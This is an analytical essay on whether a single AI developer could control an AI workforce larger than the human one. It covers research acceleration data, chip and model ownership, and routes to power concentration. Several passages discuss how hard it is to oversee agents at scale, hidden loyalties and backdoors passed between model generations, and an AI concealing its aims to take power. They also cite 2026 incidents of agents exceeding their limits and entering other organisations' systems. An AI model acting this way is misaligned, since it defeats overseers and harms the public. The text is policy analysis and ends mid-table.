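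In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out for lack of data, chips or experiments. They did not think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This view carries some weight because Trammell and Wu, who had separately examined two of the main bottlenecks, also co-wrote the paper the note discusses. Cunningham and Whitfill called the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and said the most uncertain part was how much improvements in AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

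Naam is more sceptical. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

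Developers have begun to publish their own measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person several days. Its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The agents seldom did high-level planning.

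OpenAI's later figures are more useful because they cover whether the work succeeded:

| Research task | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

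The bottom row is the most relevant to the size of an AI workforce, because how efficiently a developer uses its inference chips depends heavily on the code for running models. Agents did worse at this work than at the other two kinds in the table. But success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the current level may not be a good guide to next year's.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. The company assessed 378 categories of work and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI could do.

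METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. Its November 2026 report, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that around 80 per cent of it came from using AI in research, mostly to assist human researchers.

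This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a large effect, but it has important gaps. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that METR thought progress on messier work might be slower. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so its experience doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The data METR saw included a history of inference efficiency, which matters most in Tadepalli's simulations.

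Staff impressions are a much weaker guide. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were true and the company was still progressing only twice as fast, something other than researchers' time must have been limiting its progress. METR gave these answers little weight. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group.

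Agents do worse when they have to run a whole research project. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents showed poor judgement and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. Two papers are a small sample, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's assessment in October 2026, in which David Owen and Lynette Bye concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research and development, but would claim that it could.

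Even without full automation, faster progress would mean that AI workforces reach the sizes projected for 2030 sooner. In the scenario where computing power and efficiency both grow 2.5 times a year, OpenAI's AI workforce passes 3.6 billion in early 2029. If efficiency had started growing twice as fast in October 2026, at 2.5 times every six months (6.25 times a year), the date would move to mid-2028. METR's measurements don't show that this has happened, because they mostly cover what models can do, not how much computing power they need to do it.

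### What this means for one developer's lead

If r is above 1, a small head start can become a large one. Suppose two developers with the same chips both progress as in Chan and colleagues' example, but one automates its research three months before the other. At first, the leader's models are about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. By the time the leader finishes its ninth doubling, its models are 512 times as efficient as at the start and the follower's are 37 times as efficient, so the leader can run 14 times as many AI workers. If r were 1, the lead would stay at 1.6 times, and if r were 0.8, it would shrink to 1.4 times over the same period.

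Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies therefore have a strong incentive to automate first and to take people out of the process. They also have a reason to keep their methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed so much from METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

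Rivals can still catch up by copying published ideas, hiring researchers or finding the same improvements themselves. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a four-month lag would make a developer's models a little under twice as efficient as its rivals'. At the end of the 17-month example, it would make them about 23 times as efficient. The real lag may be longer, because developers use their best models internally before they release them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

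A rival with more chips could also overtake the leader. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If research speeds up in proportion to a developer's chips, a rival with that advantage would complete the nine doublings in about 12 months instead of 17. It would overtake a leader that had started three months earlier. The leader would need a head start of more than five months to stay in front.

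## Who would own and direct the AI workforce

A developer with more chips and better models than its rivals may still not decide what most of its AI workers do. Control over an AI workforce has three parts: owning or renting the chips, supplying the model, and setting the tasks. For most AI work today, these belong to different parties:

| Work | Owner of the chips | Supplier of the model | Who sets the tasks |
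|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm uses ChatGPT | Cloud companies that rent to OpenAI | OpenAI | The law firm |
| A bank uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI | The bank |
| A programmer's Claude agent runs at SpaceX's older Memphis site | SpaceX | Anthropic | The programmer |
| OpenAI's agents do AI research | Cloud companies that rent to OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google's agents do AI research | Google | Google | Google |
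| A manufacturer runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own servers | The manufacturer | DeepSeek | The manufacturer |

A company that rents chips controls their daily use, but the owner can decline to renew the contract and may be able to cut the renter off in a dispute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of Amazon's cloud business, which banned the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Anthropic rents computing capacity in Memphis from a company that also owns a competing AI developer.

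Chip makers can also have influence. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of data centre capacity in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). Nvidia will supply all the AI chips there, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for roughly the first half of the site.

The supplier of a model decides who may use it, what it costs and which requests it should refuse. The supplier has less power when another company runs the model. OpenAI gets some of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI has no operational control over the chips involved. DeepSeek has even less power over the manufacturer in the last row, because it can't take back parameters it has published.

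Customers set most of the tasks. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic could have closed those accounts, but it couldn't have moved the agents to other work without taking them away from the customers paying for them.

A developer could therefore "have" billions of AI workers in a strong sense, where its own staff set their tasks, or in a weak sense, where it supplies their model and could withdraw it. Supplying the model would still give the developer a good deal of influence, much as a power company has over a city, but most people would call the workers its workforce only in the strong sense.

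### How much AI labour developers use themselves

OpenAI's researchers direct an AI workforce that is growing fast but is still small. Before June 2026, their agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. With 3,000 researchers, that is about 9,300 agent-workdays a day. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's inference chips is 7 million workers, about 750 times as many, though the 9,300 figure measures hours run rather than work finished.

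Spending suggests a larger share. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day. For 3,000 researchers, that comes to about $1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The true figure could be several times higher, since it is not known how far above $7,000 the heaviest users went, but customers' prices probably overstate what the computing cost OpenAI.

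Researchers also seem to get better models before customers do. Willison (2026) noticed that spending per researcher rose steeply from late July, and guesses that staff gained access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about five weeks before anyone outside the company.

### How a developer could bring the three together

A developer that wanted full control could build its own data centres, keep its best model to itself and move chips from serving customers to internal work.

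OpenAI has been trying to build its own data centres. It reportedly wanted a site in Milam County, Texas, to be the first, while its partner SoftBank wanted to own the site outright. In January 2026 they compromised by each investing $500 million in SB Energy, which will build and operate the site, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI is now designing and developing a 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County, Georgia, with no such partner so far. According to BTW Media, Oracle and SoftBank hold the hardware under Stargate, OpenAI's earlier data centre venture, but in Georgia OpenAI bears all the risk of raising money, securing power and finishing on time.

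The Georgia site won't make much difference before 2030. Its power will arrive in stages between 2028 and 2032, and OpenAI has not settled how to finance the site or who will operate it, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). County leaders value the project at $20 billion, according to W.Media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a fully equipped data centre, the 3.2 GW site would cost about $120 billion, so the county's figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

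Owning the site also adds less control than one might expect. In Ohio, OpenAI will be able to use the site for 20 years and will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available. Owning it would remove the risk that a landlord might cause trouble, but OpenAI would have to find the money years earlier. If a developer has a secure long lease, who can use the model and the chips matters more than who owns the site.

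A developer that withheld its best model would lose revenue. OpenAI says it will pay for the Ohio site with revenue and money from investors, who presumably expect revenue too. If Anthropic withheld its best model for four months and lost half its sales in that time, it would lose about $8 billion at its May 2026 sales rate. It couldn't recover much of this by releasing the model later, because rivals would probably be selling something as good by then.

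A developer can reduce the loss by selling its second-best model and keeping only the newest. A delay of a few weeks, such as OpenAI may have had with Astra, costs very little. A developer can also have good reasons for keeping a model back. In August 2026, early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking led OpenAI to tighten security, so that even its own researchers could run the model only in more secure research environments, Fortune (2026) reports. A developer that restricts a model for safety may still gain an advantage from being the only one to use it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or that advantage mattered more to the developer.

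The same episode shows how quickly a developer can move chips between research projects. In the week after the new restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total fell by only around 2 per cent. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total.

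Moving chips away from customers is harder, for the commercial reasons given earlier, and OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips at all. But a growing developer can raise its internal share without taking chips from customers or breaking contracts. Suppose it has 2 million H100-equivalents, half of them serving customers, and quadruples its stock to 8 million in a year. It could double the computing power that customers get, to 2 million, and still have 6 million for itself, which would raise its internal share from half to three quarters. It would give up the extra sales it could have made, which might be large when demand is growing as fast as it did in 2026.

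### The case for several comparable workforces

No developer is far ahead in the quality of its publicly available models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model's answers they prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's best model scored 1,424, so voters would prefer it to Anthropic's about 39 per cent of the time. These votes are better evidence about chatbots than about agents that work alone for days, where the gaps may be wider.

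Computing power is also fairly evenly spread. Among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had the most, about 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the least. If all five ran equally efficient models, the largest AI workforce would be about 2.8 times the size of the smallest, a tiny difference compared with the uncertainty about how large any of them is. OpenAI's competitors are still spending heavily. Meta has committed more than $250 billion to a single campus in Louisiana, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*.

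Open-weight models let companies that don't train models have their own AI workforce, but the four-month gap between these models and the best closed ones can change. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

A company with access to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Li and Bye estimate that a given set of chips can run 11 to 58 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents as frontier agents. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore run at least as many agents as the leader, and possibly several times more, if it used DeepSeek's model and the leader used the best one. But the leader could switch to an equally efficient model for the same jobs, and would then run ten times as many agents as the smaller company. Open-weight models therefore mostly reduce the leader's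 advantage in quality, and it can still run more agents for as long as it has more chips.

The original claim could be true of several developers at once, each with an AI workforce larger than the human one. In the scenario where an AI workforce grows 6.25-fold a year, a developer with a third as many AI workers as the leader would pass 3.6 billion seven months after the leader did.

### The case for one winner

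A research feedback loop is the most plausible way for one developer to get far ahead of the others. It could turn a head start of a few months into a 14-fold lead in AI workers, as in the earlier example, but only if the returns to research effort are above 1.

Economies of scale would work more slowly. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If two developers each spend $20 billion a year on research and training, the one with $100 billion in sales spends a fifth of its revenue on this, while the one with $25 billion spends four fifths. The larger developer can charge less or buy more chips. Customers may also stay with a product they already use, which would help a leader keep its position after its models stop being the best.

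Programming shows signs of this. Claude Code produced 83 per cent of the agent-written work that Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) could identify on public GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. The figure is rough, because it counts different units for different agents and leaves out private code and agents that don't label their work. But it suggests that one developer can have most of a market even when voters can barely tell its models from its rivals'.

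Secrecy makes any lead last longer. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, so rivals could learn much less from its publications. Secrecy also makes a lead harder to see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up development within companies. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing.

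Over the next two or three years, several developers with comparable AI workforces still look more likely than one dominant developer. At current rates of progress, a lead of a few months gives less advantage than a twofold difference in efficiency, which a rival can offset with more chips. To pull far ahead, one developer would probably need both a self-sustaining research loop and enough secrecy to stop others from copying the results. Economies of scale alone seem too slow to create such a lead, especially when Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

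### How efficiency gains help both leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues describe how the same progress can spread AI more widely and keep the leaders ahead. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets from each dollar it spends on computing for training. In symbols,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h turns dollars into computing operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both have improved a great deal. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

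This has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the largest investors reach new capabilities first.

For example, suppose a new capability costs $10 billion to train and that cost falls by a factor of three each year. A leader that spends $10 billion has it immediately. A company that spends $2 billion gets it after a year and a half, and one that spends $100 million after a little over four years. By the time the smallest company catches up, the leader's $10 billion buys training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

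How much the leader gains depends on the work. Better models stop being useful once performance on a job reaches its ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s. An AI workforce that processes invoices may soon reach that point, after which smaller developers can do the job equally well. In share trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues add that large investors can run more or faster copies even when everyone's models are equally good. This advantage matters most for the size of a workforce.

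Several of the paper's assumptions have become less realistic since 2023. It starts from a simple case in which each developer spends a constant amount, has equal access to better methods and can use only models it trains itself. It then explains how reality differs from this case, and those differences have grown. The paper cites evidence that large investors were doubling their spending on training computing every two years, whereas OpenAI's total spending on computing was set to triple in 2026 alone. Such growth in spending strengthens the performance effect.

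Open-weight models have strengthened the access effect. A company can now download for free a model that is a few months behind the best, instead of waiting years until it can afford to train one. But agents that reason at length and work for hours need far more computing power to run than the chatbots of 2023 did, so a small company can run fewer useful AI workers on a free model than it might expect.

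Pilz and colleagues also suggested, in a footnote, that leaders might one day use "automated workers" to improve their own efficiency further. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests this has begun. If leaders keep those gains secret, the performance effect will arrive well before the access effect.

### Would the developer control its own agents?

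A developer could own the chips, keep the model to itself and set every task, and still not control what its agents do. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents went beyond the tasks and limits their developers had set, including by getting into other organisations' computer systems.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a model. In the first half of 2026, they also had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. These interventions limit how much work agents can do, but they also give people a chance to notice problems. As agents need less help, they will do more work, and their developer will see less of how they do it.

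Supervision gets much harder as the AI workforce grows. A developer with 5,000 staff and 7 million AI workers would have 1,400 AI workers for each employee. If all the staff supervised full-time, they could spend about 20 seconds a day on each AI worker. With 3.6 billion AI workers, they could spend 0.04 seconds. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which people still direct the work while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person in those companies would produce the output of at most 1,000 workers, while each employee supervising 3.6 billion AI workers would be responsible for 720,000 of them. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

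Checking a sample of the work would help with quality more than with safety. Suppose 7 million AI workers each do one task a day, and staff check 10,000 of these tasks at random. This would give them a very good estimate of the average quality. But if one task in a million were seriously harmful, there would be seven a day, and staff would catch about one every 100 days, out of the roughly 700 that had happened in that time.

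AI systems could supervise each other. If one supervisor could watch 100 workers, and another could watch 100 supervisors, four levels of supervisors would be enough for 3.6 billion workers, with 36 supervisors at the top reporting to people. Heads of large companies also rely on managers to watch most employees, but a human manager usually doesn't share all the faults of the people being managed, while an AI supervisor built from the same model as its workers might overlook the mistakes they make. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They also expect people who do less of the research themselves to lose the expertise needed to spot problems. If the agents are training their successors, unnoticed faults could carry over into the next model.

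Developers have some advantages over ordinary employers. They can test a model thousands of times before they put it to work, record everything it does and change all its copies at once. But tests are less informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested, records are useful only if agents can't alter them, and copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation.

A developer can also turn its agents off. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. The company later paused some training for two weeks. These pauses were expensive but possible, because people could still do much of the work and most customers were unaffected. A developer whose research, security and income all depended on billions of AI workers would find it much harder to stop them, even with good reason.

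## What power such a workforce would give

If a developer did keep control of its AI workers, it could use them for things that now need the cooperation of many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this need for cooperation is an important limit on power. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but after a public outcry Nixon had to accept a new one. An AI official would refuse such an order only if someone had trained it to.

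A coup may need few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene, perhaps because it is afraid or thinks the outcome is already settled. A plotter would therefore gain little from replacing ten soldiers with AI. AI would help more afterwards, because a new ruler with enough of it to run the government and the economy would no longer need everyone else to turn up for work.

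Ordinary workers have power too, because they can stop working. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize, even by locking up the worker. A general strike would do little harm to a ruler whose factories, power stations and tax offices ran on AI. Governments also need people's taxes, which gives them a reason to keep voters healthy, educated and in work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, as it often has in countries that rely on oil revenue.

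AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. At $50 to $100 an hour, a billion dollars buys a year's work from 5,000 to 10,000 engineers, and an employer has to find and organise them and persuade them that the project is worth doing. At the $1 to $10 an hour that Epoch AI gave for debugging with GPT-5, a billion dollars buys the equivalent of a year's work from 50,000 to 500,000 engineers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon has about 1.5 million staff. Hadshar expects wealth and power to reinforce each other more strongly when projects of that size no longer need so many people to agree to work on them.

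These limits on power would weaken at different times. To get round officials who refuse to cooperate, a leader needs AI that can do their jobs. Ordinary workers lose their bargaining power only when AI can do most kinds of work for less than the wages people will accept. Before then, automation might help some of them. If AI could design buildings in minutes, for example, builders could probably ask for higher wages.

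### AI that puts one leader first

A head of state could try to fill the army and the civil service with AI that follows his orders even when they break the law. Davidson and colleagues call this a "singular loyalty". This plan would require AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, institutions willing to replace people with it, and a leader with enough authority to decide whose orders it follows.

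Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure for these systems to obey the law, but worry that this pressure could fail in an emergency. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Even careful rules might not cover a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the president disagree about what is legal. AI may also be easier to deceive than a person, because a robot may have only the information its controllers give it, whereas an officer who doubts an order can ring a colleague.

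A leader who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would be unlikely to run short of AI workers. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and a little over 2 million civilian federal employees, which together is about half of the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Much military work is physical, however, so replacing the soldiers would also take a very large number of robots. The leader might not have to replace most of the officials, because loyal AI could matter more in an electoral commission than in a much larger department that pays pensions.

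This danger comes mainly from heads of state and generals, and it can arise even if no developer is far ahead. A president could buy AI from several companies and insist that all of it obey him. The head of a developer could do something similar on a smaller scale by replacing engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, even one that a human engineer would have reported to the press.

### Hidden loyalties

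A developer could also build AI that appears to serve its customers but secretly works for the developer's chief executive. The executive would need AI researchers capable of building such a system, and would have to involve few enough people that nobody noticed. Auditors would have to miss the hidden loyalty, and governments or armies would have to buy the AI.

Davidson and colleagues describe how loyalty to a company executive could spread through successive AI models. The executive tells the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation builds the next, and so on until one controls military equipment. The first step is the hardest because other AI systems might detect it and object, whereas later generations would already be loyal to the executive.

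There is limited evidence that a hidden loyalty could work. Researchers have trained models to hide an objective, but the deception so far is basic and easy to discover. They can also plant a backdoor, which makes a model do one particular thing when given a rare input. A hidden loyalty would be much harder to build, because the AI would have to judge how to serve the people it was secretly loyal to in situations nobody had planned for. It is unclear whether better AI will help those who hide loyalties more than those who look for them. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about cases where auditors have weaker AI than the developer or can't see the training data.

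A fairly small AI workforce could build a hidden loyalty into a model. A few thousand AI researchers could replace the human research staff of a company like OpenAI, if they were good enough. Every copy of the model they built would have the same loyalty. This could turn the weak form of control, in which a developer supplies AI workers but its customers set the tasks, into the strong form. If the model did the work of a billion people in other companies, the developer would in effect have its own staff in all of them.

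The harm a hidden loyalty in a developer's models could do would depend on the developer's market share. If four developers each supplied a quarter of a government's AI, a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would affect a quarter of the systems, and the others could watch for strange behaviour. That protection would fail if all four had used the same company's AI to build their products.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

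The size of the workforce matters most when a few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's. For this to happen, one developer would have to be far ahead of the others and keep its best models from most of its own staff, perhaps for security reasons. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can greatly out-think the rest.

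Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. OpenAI would have roughly that many if its computing power grew 2.5 times a year. If an AI as capable as a person needed as much computing power as a human brain, those chips could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, a wide range because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Since the copies could work longer hours than people, they would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. The bottom of that range is below Epoch AI's central count for OpenAI in 2025, but Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that is better than the top human experts.

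Even an AI workforce much smaller than the human one could greatly outnumber the people working in a single field. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. If one in twenty of them, or a million, works on weapons, they do 10 million person-years of work in a decade. Twenty million AI workers could match that in six months, and Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI's chips could support that many expert-level AI researchers. The AI workers would not necessarily develop ten years' worth of weapons in six months, because somebody would still have to build and test the weapons.

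Davidson and colleagues suggest several ways to use such an advantage:

- The group could hack into military robots. If one company's AI had designed most of the robots, they might all share the same weaknesses.
- It could design new weapons and build them secretly in automated factories.
- It could plan election campaigns, find gaps in the constitution and work out which officials to win over. In one scenario, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells them all that the coup already has the army's support.

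Only the second of these needs a large new industrial base, but the first works only in countries that already rely heavily on military robots. The third is closest to what present AI can do, but it is the hardest to assess because nobody knows how much better an AI could be than a good political strategist. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but almost none were in mature democracies, so those coups offer little evidence of how far good advice would help there.

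### Getting rich within the law

Hadshar also describes how a developer could gain power without breaking the law. A developer with a temporary monopoly on AI that can do most jobs might earn trillions of dollars a year. It could use the money to lobby governments, buy other companies and develop new technology, until no government could easily make an important decision against its wishes.

The leading AI developers are a long way from this at present:

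| | Yearly revenue, income or output | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers together, October 2026 | $135 billion | 0.1% |
| Walmart, the largest company by revenue | $680 billion | 0.6% |
| Leading AI developers at the end of 2027, if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year | $1 trillion | 0.9% |
| The US economy | About $28 trillion | About 25% |
| Income of all the world's workers | About $60 trillion | Slightly over 50% |

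The percentages overstate the companies' size relative to the economy, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers and economic output doesn't. Competition would also keep the developers' revenue well below the value of the labour their AI replaced. The economic route to power therefore depends on a developer having a near-monopoly for years.

In the extreme case, which Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world", one country or company ends up with more than 99 per cent of the world's resources. She argues that it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that a group inside it might later do the same to everyone else.

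Growth alone would take a long time to produce this result. If one economy grew 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world 3 per cent, it would need about 20 years to go from half of world output to 99 per cent. A company that started with 1 per cent and grew at the same rate would first need another 20 years to reach half. AI might make growth much faster than 30 per cent, but the other conditions would still have to hold throughout.

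A company could have a great deal of influence with a much smaller AI workforce. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, and a council of officials and executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing used for American AI. When economic models produced by the council's own AI predict disaster, he drops the idea without anyone having to threaten him.

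The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year. For AI companies to provide more than half of that at the present corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, as that scenario requires, they would have to make about $12 trillion of taxable profit, more than a tenth of world output. But a government may give in to an industry that provides much less than half its revenue, particularly if it also depends on that industry to run its offices and defend its networks.

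### Could a government simply turn it off?

A developer has no army, and its AI workers run in data centres that are easy to find. A 3 GW data centre needs land, permits, cooling and as much electricity as a large city. A government could arrest the directors or have a court freeze the company's accounts. It could also cut off the electricity, which would stop the software immediately. People who have power today, including voters and the press, would also fight hard to keep it.

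Hadshar accepts that the usual response from governments and regulators might be enough. She worries that they may not understand what is happening in time, particularly if AI progress is fast, companies keep it secret and officials rely on those companies' AI for advice. A government might also hesitate to turn off AI that its hospitals and armed forces depend on. Officials who took over a developer might keep its AI workers running for their own purposes. Control of force and electricity is therefore a strong safeguard against a company that tries to rule alone, but it gives no protection against a president who already controls both.

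Software also needs people or machines to do physical work. Davidson and colleagues assume that robots will become cheap, citing a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 once factories mass-produce them. Replacing all physical workers would take hundreds of millions of robots. A coup might take only thousands, if a few battalions' worth could seize the capital and other forces stayed out. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company's AI makes years of technical progress in a few months, and the company fills new factories with robots that can do many kinds of work. The government then moves to break up the company as a monopoly, and the company's chief executive has the robots make armed drones.

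That would require an industrial base that no AI developer has today. Armies don't yet have the robots either. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 30 per cent chance that any G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. One system would count, so the chance that an army will have enough for a coup by then must be considerably lower.

Rivals and customers will have AI as well. As long as several developers have comparable models, a plot that relies on one company's AI being far ahead is unlikely to work, and other companies' AI could help expose it. Competition does less to restrain a head of state who can get AI from all of them. Hadshar also thinks a group of AI companies and governments could become much more powerful than everyone else without any one of them dominating the others. Most people would lose influence in that case too, though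 probably less than under a single ruler.

A would-be ruler would also have to trust the AI. The need for trust is a real deterrent after the 2026 incidents in which agents ignored their limits. Davidson and colleagues point out that it deters plotters only if the AI is visibly unreliable. An AI that hid its own aims might help the plotters win and then take power from them.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason for doubting these scenarios. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a technology brings benefits and risks when people use it, not when developers invent it, and that there are many steps in between. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to make full use of the technology. The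 process can be slow even when the need for change is clear. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows how much this costs.

On this view, AI that improved itself would not gain power over society much sooner, because the obstacles are outside the AI. A better model can't make a parliament change the law or an army trust a new weapon. People would have years to see what was happening and respond at each stage.

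Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, both skills a plotter would want. But a later UK government study found that AI was more persuasive than expert canvassers and other skilled persuaders in ordinary chats. Changing someone's mind in a chat is very different from persuading a general to support a coup, but the result makes it harder to assume that skilled humans are already about as persuasive as anyone or anything can be.

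Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between armies could force them to adopt AI quickly, and that an emergency could remove the usual checks. That may well happen with particular weapons, but it seems less likely for a whole army or civil service. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even a slow change can be unlike any earlier one. If AI took 30 years to replace most workers, they would have longer to defend their interests but could still end up with nothing to bargain with.

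Slow adoption also gives much less protection from the developer itself. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own models for research, often before customers can, and they don't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. If everyone else adopts AI slowly, the gap between them and the developer grows. Hadshar cites these delays as one reason to expect a few organisations to have much larger AI workforces than the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about armies, ministries and the wider economy than about secret research inside an AI company.

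### How large the workforce would have to be

Most of the dangerous uses described here would need far fewer AI workers than there are people in work:

| Use of the AI workers | Rough number needed | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
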